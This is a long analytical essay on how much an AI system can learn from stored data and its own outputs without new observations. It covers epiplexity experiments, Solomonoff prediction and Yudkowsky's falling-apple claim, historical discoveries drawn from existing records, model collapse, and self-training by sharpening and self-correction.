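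A few lines of ordinary code can calculate the last row of rule 30 with 64 × 48 = 3,072 cell updates, far less arithmetic than even the smallest of these transformers performs to make one prediction. By the formal definition, the last rows should contain almost no noise for an observer with that much time, because a short, fast program predicts them perfectly. The networks didn't find that program. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that they search only one architecture and one learning method, and they expect the resulting errors to leave their conclusions intact in most cases. For rule 30, the error seems to account for nearly the whole result, unless one reads the result as a finding about transformers only. An AI that could write and run its own code would not be limited in the same way.

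The gap arises because the definition refers to the best program that exists. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) calls epiplexity a static quantity because it measures how much structure is available, regardless of how learning actually proceeds.

In another experiment, some networks did seem to find the short program. The task was to predict 64 steps of rule 54. Some networks had to produce the last row directly, while others wrote out intermediate rows first. With little computing, the direct networks did better, and their estimated structure rose as they used more computing, probably because they were learning more kinds of travelling patterns and collisions. Past a certain point, the step-by-step networks suddenly overtook them, and the estimated structure fell sharply. These networks had probably learned the rule itself and were applying it repeatedly. Finzi and colleagues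 think this is rare outside toy examples. The equivalent for photographs or text would be simulating the physics that produced them, which would take far more computing than anyone has.

### When the learner wrote the program

Unlike the networks in these experiments, a closed system that makes its own synthetic data already has the program that generated the data. Noguer i Alonso (2026), in *Financial Epiplexity*, considers a simulator of financial crises. A learner that sees only the simulated prices has to discover how falling prices force investors to sell, which makes prices fall further. If the learner also receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the prices given the code can collapse, because there is little left to discover.

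Even a learner that has a simulator's code can benefit from learned shortcuts if the simulator takes an hour to produce an answer and the learner has only a second. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) describes particle physics simulations as turning structure that is implicit in the theory into a form that other programs can use, such as a fast approximate model trained on the results. Physicists can then compare the theory with measurements much sooner, though the simulation itself gives them no new evidence about whether the theory is true.

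This kind of speedup could matter for recursive self-improvement, since an AI that answers in a second what used to take it an hour can try far more ideas. But it helps only with questions the AI could already answer slowly.

### Gaps and order

Predicting data can also require more reasoning than producing them did. Finzi and colleagues borrow an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. A mystery writer can choose the murderer first and add the clues afterwards, but a reader has to infer the murderer's name from the clues. A model trained to predict the text of such books might therefore learn a kind of reasoning that the writers never used.

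To test this, the researchers ran rule 30 for four steps on rows of 32 cells and hid up to five of the starting cells from the network. A trivial program can make these data by running the rule and deleting a few cells. The network reached the best possible loss, apparently by trying out values for the missing cells and discarding those that didn't fit. Its estimated structure increased with the number of hidden cells, but the computing needed grew exponentially with that number. Working backwards can therefore bring out a lot, but it sometimes takes more computing than is feasible.

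The experiment that comes closest to the optimists' claim about stored data used records of chess games from the website Lichess. One version of the data listed each game's moves and then its final position, while the other put the position first. Moves determine the final position, so predicting it in the first version only requires replaying them. In the second, the network has to infer how a game could have led to that position. Both the loss and the estimated epiplexity were higher when the position came first.

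The researchers then trained both networks briefly on two new tasks. The networks did equally well at difficult chess puzzles, but the one that had seen positions first was significantly better at judging which side was ahead. Rearranging existing games had therefore produced a better network. The model was small, with 10 million weights, and only one of the two tasks showed a benefit, so the result is evidence that such gains exist but doesn't show that they are large.

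### How much does extra computing bring out?

Finzi and colleagues also combine the loss-curve method with published scaling laws, which are formulas for how a language model's loss falls as the model and its training text grow. For a fixed collection of text, while computing is scarce, the estimated structure grows roughly as the 0.19th power of the computing used, so ten times as much computing would bring out about 55% more structure. As computing increases without limit, the estimate levels off at a ceiling that depends on the amount of text. Doubling the text would raise that ceiling by about 65%.

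These figures suggest that the usual way of training gets steeply diminishing returns from more computing when the data stay the same. They share the weaknesses of the loss-curve method, and they apply to networks that learn by predicting text. They don't limit what a system could gain by using the text to derive something new, such as a proof.

### Is the structure any use?

High epiplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task. A network could learn a lot about the cells under rule 54 and be no better at designing chips. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge this and argue only that a model that has learned more structure has more it might reuse elsewhere. In their comparison, ordinary web text had the most structure, followed by chess games and then small images, in which over 99% of the information was noise. That ordering fits the observation that training on text improves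 a wider range of abilities than training on images. Even in text, structure made up only a tiny fraction of the total information.

*Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, August 2026), a follow-up that shares two authors with the original paper, described the link between epiplexity and performance on new tasks as "largely untested". The researchers trained separate small models on five collections of text. Models whose text had higher estimated epiplexity tended to score better on seven language tests. The correlation was strong (0.88), but with only five collections, chance alone would produce one at least this strong about one time in twenty (p = 0.05). When the researchers used epiplexity to choose training text for a larger model, its average score was 43.3%, compared with 42.8% for the best existing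 method and 42.2% with no selection.

They also built a nearly closed system from two copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. One copy wrote text and the other trained on it. The writer received a reward when its text raised the learner's estimated epiplexity, and no outside checker judged the text. The learner then went through the usual training for GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and averaged 76.7, compared with 73.9 for the original GPT-2.

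Most of this gain had nothing to do with epiplexity, because a learner trained on text from an unchanging writer reached 76.0. About four-fifths of the rise came from a single test of grammatical judgement, on which the original model's scores varied widely from run to run. The learner also got somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. When both copies started with random weights, the procedure had essentially no effect on the score. This suggests that whatever the learner gained came from structure GPT-2 had already learned from human writing, as one would expect if computation was bringing out something already there.

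### Facts about the outside world

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives "epiplexity" a second meaning, the mutual information between an agent's internal state and the hidden structure of its environment. The data-processing inequality does apply to this quantity, so an agent can't acquire more of it than its data contain. A closed system can therefore keep gaining epiplexity in the original sense, by working out further consequences of its stored data, but its epiplexity in the second sense can't exceed a fixed limit.

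Suppose an AI has to predict how fast a new training program will run on a particular chip. If its stored manuals fully describe the chip's timing, it can calculate the answer, and more computing power will let it finish sooner. If the manuals leave out how much the chip slows down when it gets hot, and nothing else in its data helps determine this, someone will have to run the program and time it.

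## How much can be worked out about the world from few observations?

A chip's manual that never mentions heat can still contain evidence about it. If the manual lists the times from a series of tests, and the later tests took longer, a careful reader might guess that the chip slows down as it warms up. But the later tests could also have taken longer because the memory was filling up. Scientific archives contain many hints of this kind, and people disagree about how much a very good reasoner could work out from them.

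### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), which is mostly a story, makes the boldest claim on the optimistic side. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars start to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256, one star each second as seen from Earth. People read the changes as binary digits. After a month and a half they have 4,194,304 digits, which seem to form a grid, and the flickering stops. After years of work, the two leading theories are that the grid shows objects in a five-dimensional space and that it encodes a cellular automaton. A second grid begins ten years after the first, and its first 128 bits fit the five-dimensional theory but none of the main versions of the cellular automaton theory.

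Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He then imagines a Bayesian superintelligence watching the world through a webcam. This AI assigns probabilities to hypotheses and updates them correctly as evidence comes in. Yudkowsky writes that by the third frame of a falling apple, it would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. The theory would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis" compared with Newton's mechanics, but "still a hypothesis under direct consideration". The AI might guess the theory from the first frame if it could see a bent blade of grass.

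People who quote the sentence often omit the qualification about Newton. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a forum essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, quotes it without those words. The qualification matters because proposing a theory takes far less evidence than accepting it. Yudkowsky points out that when Riemann invented the geometry Einstein would later need, no one had a physical use for it.

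He also accepts that there are limits. One more bit of data can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and a bit that is unrelated to a question gives no information about it. He complains that people hear "bounded" and assume the bound is small. Yet in his own story, a whole civilisation thought for years and still had two possible theories, and it took about two minutes of new data to decide between them.

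### The ideal predictor

Yudkowsky's ideal is a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It starts with every program that could be producing the data and gives a program of L bits a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so shorter programs count for more. It discards programs whose output conflicts with the data so far, then predicts the next bit by a weighted vote of those that remain.

*A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) credits Solomonoff with proving in 1978 that the method's total squared error is finite, however long the data go on. The error here is the difference between the method's probabilities and those of someone who knows the true law. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes this as the key result in favour of the method, because the bound on the total depends only on the Kolmogorov complexity K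 of the true law (the length of the shortest program for it). For data without any randomness, *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives a simple version, in which the sum runs over all the bits:

sum of (1 − probability given to the correct bit) ≤ K × ln 2.

The true program is K bits long and has a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, and the method never discards it. The probability that the method gives to the whole sequence therefore never falls below 2⁻ᴷ. That probability is the product of the probabilities it gives to each correct bit in turn, so it at least halves whenever the method gives the correct bit a probability of one half or less. This can happen at most K times. If a 1,000-bit program generates the data, the method makes at most 1,000 such mistakes, however long it keeps predicting.

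The known laws of physics fit on a few pages, but the theorem supports Yudkowsky less than that suggests, because K is the complexity of whatever produces the data. For a webcam, that includes the camera, the lighting and the apple as well as the law of gravity, and the description of the scene may be much longer than the law. The theorem also limits how many mistakes the method makes, but not when it makes them, so the method could predict apples perfectly for a century and then make its next mistake at an eclipse.

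More importantly, the theorem is about predicting the next bit. If two laws agree about everything the camera will ever record, the method can predict perfectly without determining which is true. It starts with every program, including those that calculate general relativity's predictions, so the theory is already "under consideration" before the first frame. The three frames matter only if they make the theory more probable. No computer could run the method exactly, so an observer with limited computing power would do worse.

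### What the camera records

A 640 by 480 colour frame at 24 bits per pixel contains about 7.4 million bits, so three frames contain about 22 million. Nearly all of those bits describe the apple's skin, the background and the camera's noise, so they do little to narrow down which law is correct. If every bit halved the number of hypotheses, three frames would be far more than enough to pick out a law that takes a few thousand bits to write down.

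At 30 frames a second, three frames span a fifteenth of a second. An apple that has just left the branch falls about 2 centimetres in that time, or ten pixels if the picture shows a metre from top to bottom. Measuring the apple's position to a tenth of a pixel would give its acceleration to within about 5%, which is four or five bits of information. Three positions can't show whether the acceleration is constant, because motion at constant acceleration has three unknowns (the starting position, the starting speed and the acceleration) and so can fit any three positions exactly. Testing this would require a fourth frame.

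Telling the theories of gravity apart is much harder. Suppose the camera follows the apple as it falls one metre, and each pixel covers 2 millimetres. Under Newton's law, gravity gets stronger as the apple gets closer to the Earth's centre, by about three parts in ten million over that distance. Compared with a constant acceleration, this moves the apple by about a twenty-thousandth of a millimetre. The corrections from relativity depend on the square of the ratio of the apple's speed to the speed of light. After a metre the apple is moving at 4.4 metres per second, so the corrections are of order 10⁻¹⁶ and shift the apple by less than the width of a proton.

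Averaging many measurements would reduce the error, but only by a factor of the square root of their number. Getting from a tenth of a pixel to 10⁻¹⁶ metres requires reducing the error by a factor of about a trillion, so it would take about 10²⁴ measurements. At 30 a second, that would take around 10¹⁵ years, even if the camera's errors were perfectly random.

Bayes' rule shows what this means for a reasoner who is comparing two laws, A and B:

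new odds = old odds × (probability of the record if A is true ÷ probability of the record if B is true).

When both laws make the record equally probable, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*. More thinking can't change the fraction, though it may change which law seems simpler and so more plausible to begin with. For a falling apple, someone who prefers simpler laws would favour constant acceleration, the least accurate of the three.

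A computational physicist who writes as titotal argued in detail against the apple claim in 2023. The argument addresses a stronger version than Yudkowsky wrote, in which three frames make Newtonian gravity highly probable, and one frame each of an apple and some grass makes general relativity fairly probable. titotal chose this version on the grounds that a theory is of little practical use when it is just one on a long list of possibilities.

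In titotal's main example, two apples fall side by side. They speed up together and don't move towards each other, which seems to count against the idea that masses attract. The attraction between two 0.1-kilogram apples half a metre apart is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which moves each apple about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal gives a distance about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic slip, which doesn't affect the conclusion.) A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. To measure this kind of force in the eighteenth century, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

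Other explanations fit the video at least as well. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything equally. Universal attraction would explain the video only if there were an unseen object about 10²⁵ times heavier than anything in the picture. titotal also says that the essay's own pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics, made with software that contained neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's.

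This argument is convincing about the apple, but less so about webcams in general. titotal grants that a few frames might be enough to work out that the world contains solid objects in three dimensions, which is a lot to learn from so little. Two thousand more frames of the apple would add very little, but a camera pointed at the sky for a year would record the paths of the Sun and Moon, which rule out many theories that a falling apple doesn't.

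### Thinkism and prior knowledge

Kevin Kelly's objection applies to all of science. In *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium, he argues that no intelligence could discover how the human body works just by reading and thinking about all the scientific literature. He says physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would "know nothing new" about subatomic particles without a collider. They could simulate an atom or a cell, but would still have to test the simulation against the real thing.

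Michael Anissimov replied in *Think Twice* (2013) that people often fail to combine what they already have. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, yet the first known flight was in 1783. He agrees that science needs experiments but doubts that it needs as many as people run. He suggests that a more intelligent researcher might learn from ten experiments what a less intelligent one learns from a thousand, but he gives no case in which anyone has counted both.

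His most striking evidence is that half the people in one study recognised Napoleon from a portrait of six pixels by seven, about 168 bits of data. But those people already knew what Napoleon looked like. Someone who knows 5,000 faces needs only about 12 bits to pick out one of them, and someone who had never seen Napoleon's face couldn't name him even from a perfect photograph.

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* argues more generally that inference takes steps, and that the only way to skip some of them is to reuse knowledge from elsewhere. It concludes that an AI that is superintelligent but knows nothing about the world couldn't exist.

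The essay doesn't estimate how many steps it would take to discover gravity, so it doesn't establish that the process must be slow. The argument about prior knowledge also supports the optimists. An AI trained on a large archive of human writing starts out knowing a great deal, so it may learn far more from a new observation than a newborn mind with a webcam would learn from the same one.

Some missing data can't be inferred, however much the reasoner already knows. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that a superintelligence might find patterns in chaotic systems that people have missed, but couldn't recover the information that chaos makes unpredictable. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, for example, measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about twenty days.

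### Discoveries in existing records

Tycho Brahe spent about twenty years measuring the positions of the planets, usually to within an arcminute or two (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree). Johannes Kepler took over the records after Tycho died in 1601. Kepler's best model with a circular orbit for Mars missed some of the positions by eight arcminutes, about a quarter of the Moon's apparent width. Older observations were often off by ten arcminutes, too much to reveal the error, but Tycho's were accurate enough for Kepler to rule out the circle. He published the elliptical orbit in 1609. He had discovered it from stored data, but its predictions still needed testing. In November 1631, a year after Kepler's death, Pierre Gassendi watched Mercury cross the Sun on the day Kepler had predicted.

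A learner can also miss a law that its data support. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a transformer to predict planetary orbits. It predicted them well, but the researchers found that it had not learned Newton's law of gravity.

Later astronomers used records of planetary positions to look for planets nobody had seen. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier worked out from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that another planet must be pulling on it, and Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of the position Le Verrier had predicted. Le Verrier later proposed another hidden planet, Vulcan, to explain an unexpected shift in Mercury's orbit, but it didn't exist. The reasoning was much the same both times, and astronomers needed telescopes to find out that it was right only the first time.

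General relativity was the real explanation of Mercury's orbit. Its equations give a shift of 43 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is a sixtieth of an arcminute), and Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) stresses that Einstein adjusted nothing to get that number. A hidden planet could explain almost any shift, because astronomers were free to choose its mass and orbit. Suppose such a planet was equally likely to produce any shift from 0 to 100 arcseconds, and that astronomers could measure the shift to within one arcsecond either way. The hidden-planet theory would then have about a 2% chance of matching the record, so the old data would favour Einstein's theory by around fifty to one.

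Physicists still wanted a prediction of something they didn't already know, and rightly, because a theorist can keep adjusting a theory until it fits the existing data. General relativity implied that the Sun bends passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, twice the Newtonian figure. Nobody had yet managed to measure this, so existing data couldn't settle the question. Arthur Eddington, Frank Dyson and their colleagues tested the prediction during the solar eclipse of 1919.

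The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* summarises a sceptical argument by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind. He thinks an AI that learns by reducing its errors would have proposed another planet to explain Mercury's orbit, as the astronomers did, because Newton's physics worked almost everywhere else. His colleague Demis Hassabis has proposed testing this by training an AI only on information from before a cut-off in 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as HotNews.ro reported in *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026).

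Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a similar small model, with 3.29 billion weights, trained on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. The people who write the questions for such a test know the answer, so they have to avoid giving hints. A model that passed would show that it could propose the theory from old records, but people in 1911 would still have needed to observe an eclipse to test it.

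Medicine has a clearer example of a discovery drawn from already published research. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, noticed two sets of papers that didn't refer to each other. One reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily and reduces clumping of platelets. The other described poor blood flow and platelet clumping in people with Raynaud's disease, whose fingers and toes lose circulation in the cold. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help these patients, though he had done no experiments of his own.

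The papers made this plausible but couldn't show that the effect would be large enough to help patients. Three years later, doctors reported a double-blind trial with 32 patients. Fish oil delayed attacks in people who had Raynaud's on its own, but not in those who had it because of another illness. Swanson had not found that difference in the library.

Kelly's essay mocked a scenario in which an AI solves the protein folding problem in a few hours. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 solved much of a related problem, predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. It learned from a public database of about 170,000 shapes, built up over half a century of laboratory work, and from much larger collections of sequences. The sequences contain indirect evidence about shape. If two parts of a protein touch, a mutation in one often comes with a matching mutation in the other,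 so comparing related proteins from many species helps show which parts are in contact.

The organisers of a competition tested the predictions on proteins whose shapes laboratories had recently measured but not yet released. AlphaFold 2's predictions were often about as accurate as the measurements, but their accuracy dropped sharply for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives, because there was much less evidence about which parts touch. Even an accurate shape usually isn't enough to predict what a new drug will do to a patient.

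More recent systems work directly with the scientific literature. In 2025 Google gave its AI co-scientist, a group of cooperating language-model agents, a question that José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had answered in unpublished work: how had certain virus-like pieces of DNA spread to so many species of bacteria? Within two days, the system's top suggestion was that these pieces of DNA use tails from many different viruses, as the laboratory had found. Penadés's earlier papers contained much of the background. The AI also made several other suggestions, and the laboratory's experiments showed that this one was right.

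Historical questions can sometimes be settled without new observations. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that the historian Mark Humphries asked GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, who had made an unsigned sketchbook from 1808. Many travellers could have made the drawings, which follow a common route from Montreal to Fort William. The model named a French aristocrat, Louis-Guy-Charles-Guillaume de Rohan-Chabot, and located a travel journal of his through a citation in a 2014 doctoral dissertation. Humphries then compared the journal with the sketchbook, and the handwriting and descriptions of the journey matched. The handwriting was an outside check, but it was already in the archives.

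### When the records can't decide

Existing data seem to contain too little to settle how gravity combines with quantum mechanics. Physicists have several mathematical frameworks for this, including string theory and loop quantum gravity, but as Science 2.0 notes, they have no experimental evidence for choosing between them. The frameworks' predictions are generally expected to differ at energies about 10¹⁵ times higher than the largest collider reaches.

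In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published another approach, developed with extensive help from GPT-6 Astra. According to IO+, the work used about 400 million tokens, and the resulting theory reproduces Einstein's equations at low energies and a known formula for the entropy of black holes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised the perseverance behind it, but Jonathan Oppenheim pointed out problems that the AI had introduced, and Peter Woit called it a "publicity stunt". If the mathematics holds up, these results would show that the theory is a serious candidate but not that it is true, because any successful rival would also have to reproduce Einstein's equations at low energies.

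Whether existing data can distinguish between hypotheses depends on whether their predictions for that data differ by more than the errors in it. A good reasoner can often check this before running any experiment, by working out what each hypothesis predicts for the data.

The same check applies to the data that AI researchers use. Suppose they have trained models with between one and ten billion weights and want to predict the loss of a much larger one. Let N be the number of weights in billions. One formula gives the loss as 3 × N⁻⁰·¹, and another gives it as 1 + 2 × N⁻⁰·¹⁶. Between one and ten billion weights, the two differ by at most about 0.01. At a trillion weights, the first predicts a loss of 1.50 and the second 1.66, which could decide whether the larger model is worth building. If the few recorded losses vary by 0.02 from run to run, no amount of study will show which formula is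 right. Training a much larger model probably would. A clever researcher might instead repeat the small runs many times and average the results, which could cost far less but would still require new measurements.

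## Can a model improve by training on its own answers and judging them itself?

Repeating a training run takes time on chips, but a language model can write new training text with little compute and without observing anything. In the simplest scheme, the model writes many answers and trains on all of them, right or wrong. In a more promising scheme, it first judges the answers and then trains only on those it rates as good.

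### Why copying leads nowhere

Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. If it trains on its own answers, about 70% of them will be "yes". Training adjusts the model to minimise its loss on those answers. The loss is 0.88 bits per answer if the model keeps its probability of "yes" at 70%, 0.92 bits if it raises the probability to 80%, and 0.91 bits if it lowers it to 60%. The loss is therefore lowest when the model doesn't change, whether or not "yes" is correct.

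This holds for any model. If Q is the model's current distribution over texts and R is that of a possible successor, then

average loss of R on text from Q = H(Q) + D(Q‖R).

H(Q) is the entropy of Q. D(Q‖R), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of extra bits needed per text because R differs from Q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when R and Q are identical. So the ideal successor is an exact copy, and on average training doesn't push the weights in any direction.

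In practice the sample is finite, so the copy is never exact. A model's diversity can be measured as the chance that two texts drawn from it differ. If each new model exactly reproduces the frequencies in N texts drawn from the previous one, two draws from the new model copy the same one of those N texts with probability 1/N, and then they match. Otherwise, they are as likely to differ as two draws from the old model. Expected diversity is therefore multiplied by 1 − 1/N each generation. With N = 1,000, about 37% remains after 1,000 generations. Population geneticists use the same formula for the loss of genetic variety in small populations.

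With a million texts per generation, losing half the diversity would take almost 700,000 generations. But rare material disappears much sooner. A fact that appears in one text in a million has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of a million texts. If it is absent, a model that copied the sample exactly would never produce it again.

### Model collapse

This loss became widely known through a 2024 *Nature* paper by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They described how models trained on earlier models' output first forget improbable events and later produce a narrow range of text that bears little resemblance to the original. They call this *model collapse*. They also proved that if one repeatedly fits a bell curve to a fixed number of samples from the previous one, the curve's width shrinks to zero while its centre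 drifts further and further from the true centre.

Their language-model test used OPT-125m, a small Meta model. Training it on Wikipedia articles cut its perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Each later generation trained on text written by the previous one and did worse. By the fifth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a claim about translation into more than 100 languages. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original articles in each round, performance fell only slightly.

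"Collapse" is arguably too strong a word for this result. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, looked at the preprint's version of the experiment and found that perplexity rose at first, then fell back and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. They also reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, some of which conflict. Under one, any increase in error is collapse, while under another the error must grow without limit.

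Most of the early experiments threw away the old data at every step. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with keeping all the data. They trained small language models on a collection of children's stories, had each model write a new collection of the same size, and trained the next model from scratch. The first model, with 9 million weights, had a loss of 1.82. When they replaced the old stories with the new ones, the loss rose to 2.39 by the fourth model and 2.91 by the tenth. When they added the new stories to all the earlier ones, including the originals, the fourth model's loss was 1.74, slightly better than the first model's.

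The later models in the accumulating runs had more text to train on and so trained for longer, which means that small gain shouldn't be taken as self-improvement. In a variant with a fifth of the stories, adding three generations of synthetic text cut the loss from 2.56 to 2.28. Training on the original stories three times, with no synthetic text, cut it to 1.99. The simplest explanation is that the models still had more to learn from the originals, and that repeating them helped more than adding imitations.

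Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a result for linear regression (fitting a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions). If each round's data replace the last, the expected squared error after n rounds is n times the initial error. If the data accumulate, it is

initial error × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the initial error. The nth round supplies only 1/n of the data, so the noise it adds has less and less effect. After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times its starting value with replacement and 1.63 times with accumulation.

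A closed system can keep its old data, so model collapse is mainly an argument against discarding data. It doesn't show that closed systems must deteriorate. Keeping old data doesn't always prevent all damage, though. In the same paper, a model that generated faces still slowly got worse and stopped producing details such as glasses.

Other papers sound more pessimistic, partly because they address different questions. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable for models trained exclusively on synthetic data, which is the case where the archive is gone. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating synthetic data leaves a worse final model than training on real data alone. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that even 0.1% synthetic data can halt progress as a training set grows. These results are all compatible with a bounded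 error. If one text in a thousand comes from a source with a consistent bias, training on a larger sample of the same mixture reproduces that bias more accurately, so the error stops falling but doesn't have to rise.

### A fault in the random numbers

Some of the fastest collapses may have had a more mundane cause. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) traced one to how vLLM, a popular program for running language models, draws random numbers. To choose each next token, vLLM draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary and picks the token with the highest ratio of probability to random number. If the user sets a single seed (the starting point for the random numbers), every prompt in the batch gets the same numbers. A token that draws a very small number can then be picked at the same position in many unrelated texts. Training makes that token more probable, and if the next generation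 uses the same seed, the same small number favors it again.

The researchers had a model with 1.6 billion weights continue 4,200 passages from Wikipedia, kept half of the continuations and trained a fresh copy of the original model on those. When all prompts shared one random seed, reused in each generation, the fraction of four-word sequences that were unique fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations. With a separate seed for each prompt, it stayed above 0.99. A shared seed is unlikely to explain Shumailov and colleagues' result, because they generated text by beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and doesn't normally draw random numbers. But favouring probable text also reduces variety. When Gerstgrasser's team made their model favour likely words more strongly, the loss after ten rounds of replacement was 9.85 instead of 2.91.

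Fixing the seeds didn't make self-training beneficial. Of the eight models Liu and Han tested, five still drifted slowly, and three became incoherent within three generations even though their vocabulary stayed varied.

Learners don't make copying errors at random, so the errors can also change the data in a consistent direction. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that a series of networks, each trained on the previous one's output, can settle on a more structured dataset, much as a language may become more regular as children relearn it. These networks are much simpler than language models, and greater regularity is an improvement only when the thing being learned is regular.

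### How much outside data is enough?

The strongest claim that self-training must fail came from Hector Zenil, a computer scientist at King's College London. In the February version of *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (2026), he argued that a model must collapse if the share of its training that comes from outside sources tends to zero over successive generations. These sources include fresh human data, feedback from an environment and answers approved by an external verifier. Zenil added that an AI that improves itself with less and less outside help meets the condition for collapse by definition.

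The September version, written with Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, withdraws the claim as too strong. To see why, suppose each new model exactly reproduces its training mixture, with a share αₜ from the true distribution and the rest from the previous model. Each generation then multiplies the remaining error by 1 − αₜ. With a constant share of 1%, the error halves in 69 generations.

Now let the share be 1/(t + 2), counting generations from t = 0, so that it runs 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The fraction of the error left after n generations is

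1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1),

which tends to zero. If the share is 1/(t + 2)² instead, it runs 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, and the fraction left is

3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … = (n + 2)/(2n + 2),

which tends to one half. The outside share tends to zero both times, but the initial error disappears only in the first case. The difference is that 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, whereas 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … never exceeds 0.65.

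These sums leave out sampling errors, and part of the February claim still holds when they are included. Suppose every generation trains on 1,000 texts and the outside share is 1/(t + 2). After about a thousand generations, the model sees fewer than one outside text per generation on average, and that number keeps falling. Copying then removes diversity faster than the outside texts restore it, and the model collapses. But if the training set grows so that each generation still gets 1,000 outside texts along with a growing number of the model's own, most of the diversity survives. In this simplified setting, the number of outside texts matters more than their share. Gerstgrasser's accumulating models were similar, because the original stories stayed in the data even as their share shrank.

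Zenil also argues, in the earlier version, that a learned judge doesn't solve the problem, because it is subject to the same collapse as the model it judges. But the theorems about copying apply to a model that trains on everything it writes. A judge changes the problem by rejecting some answers, which gives training a direction.

### Sharpening

*Self-Improvement in Language Models*, a theoretical paper, explains how a model could improve by judging its own answers, even though this can't create information the model lacks. The explanation is *sharpening*, which means training the model to more often give the answers it already rates highest.

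Suppose a model writes a good proof of some theorem in 2% of its attempts and can recognise which proofs are good. It needs 50 attempts on average to find a good one, and 228 to have a 99% chance of finding one. If it then trains on the good proofs, it may be able to write one at the first attempt, because the training has stored the result of the search in its weights.

This depends on the model being better at checking answers than at producing them, as it usually is for factoring or sudoku. Suppose a model answers 30% of questions of some type correctly, and when it judges its answers, it accepts 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 27 right ones and 14 wrong ones. If it learns to reproduce the accepted answers, its accuracy will rise from 30% to 66%. If it accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, its accuracy would stay at 30%, and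 if it accepted wrong answers at a higher rate, its accuracy would fall.

Repeating the process may not help. If the judge always accepts the same mistakes, which now make up a third of what the model writes, it will accept them again and the second round will change nothing. To improve further, the model would have to become a better judge or move on to problems where it can still tell good answers from bad.

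The paper also finds that training a model on its own best answers is about as efficient as any method can be, if the model already produces good answers often enough. If it produces them too rarely, reinforcement learning can do better because the model explores new answers as it trains.

### Can models find their own mistakes?

One way to test whether a model has this advantage is to ask it to check its work. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues had a model answer a question, look for problems in its answer, and then answer again. On 200 primary-school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice common-sense questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

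Earlier papers had reported gains from self-correction, but some of them had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, which prevented it from ever changing a right answer to a wrong one. With this help, GPT-3.5's score on the mathematics problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3%.

A model that is usually right has to be a very good reviewer to benefit from reviewing its own answers. If GPT-4 had fixed a fifth of its wrong answers and spoiled only one in twenty of its right ones, it would have gained 0.9 percentage points and lost 4.8, ending at 91.6%, which is close to the measured figure.

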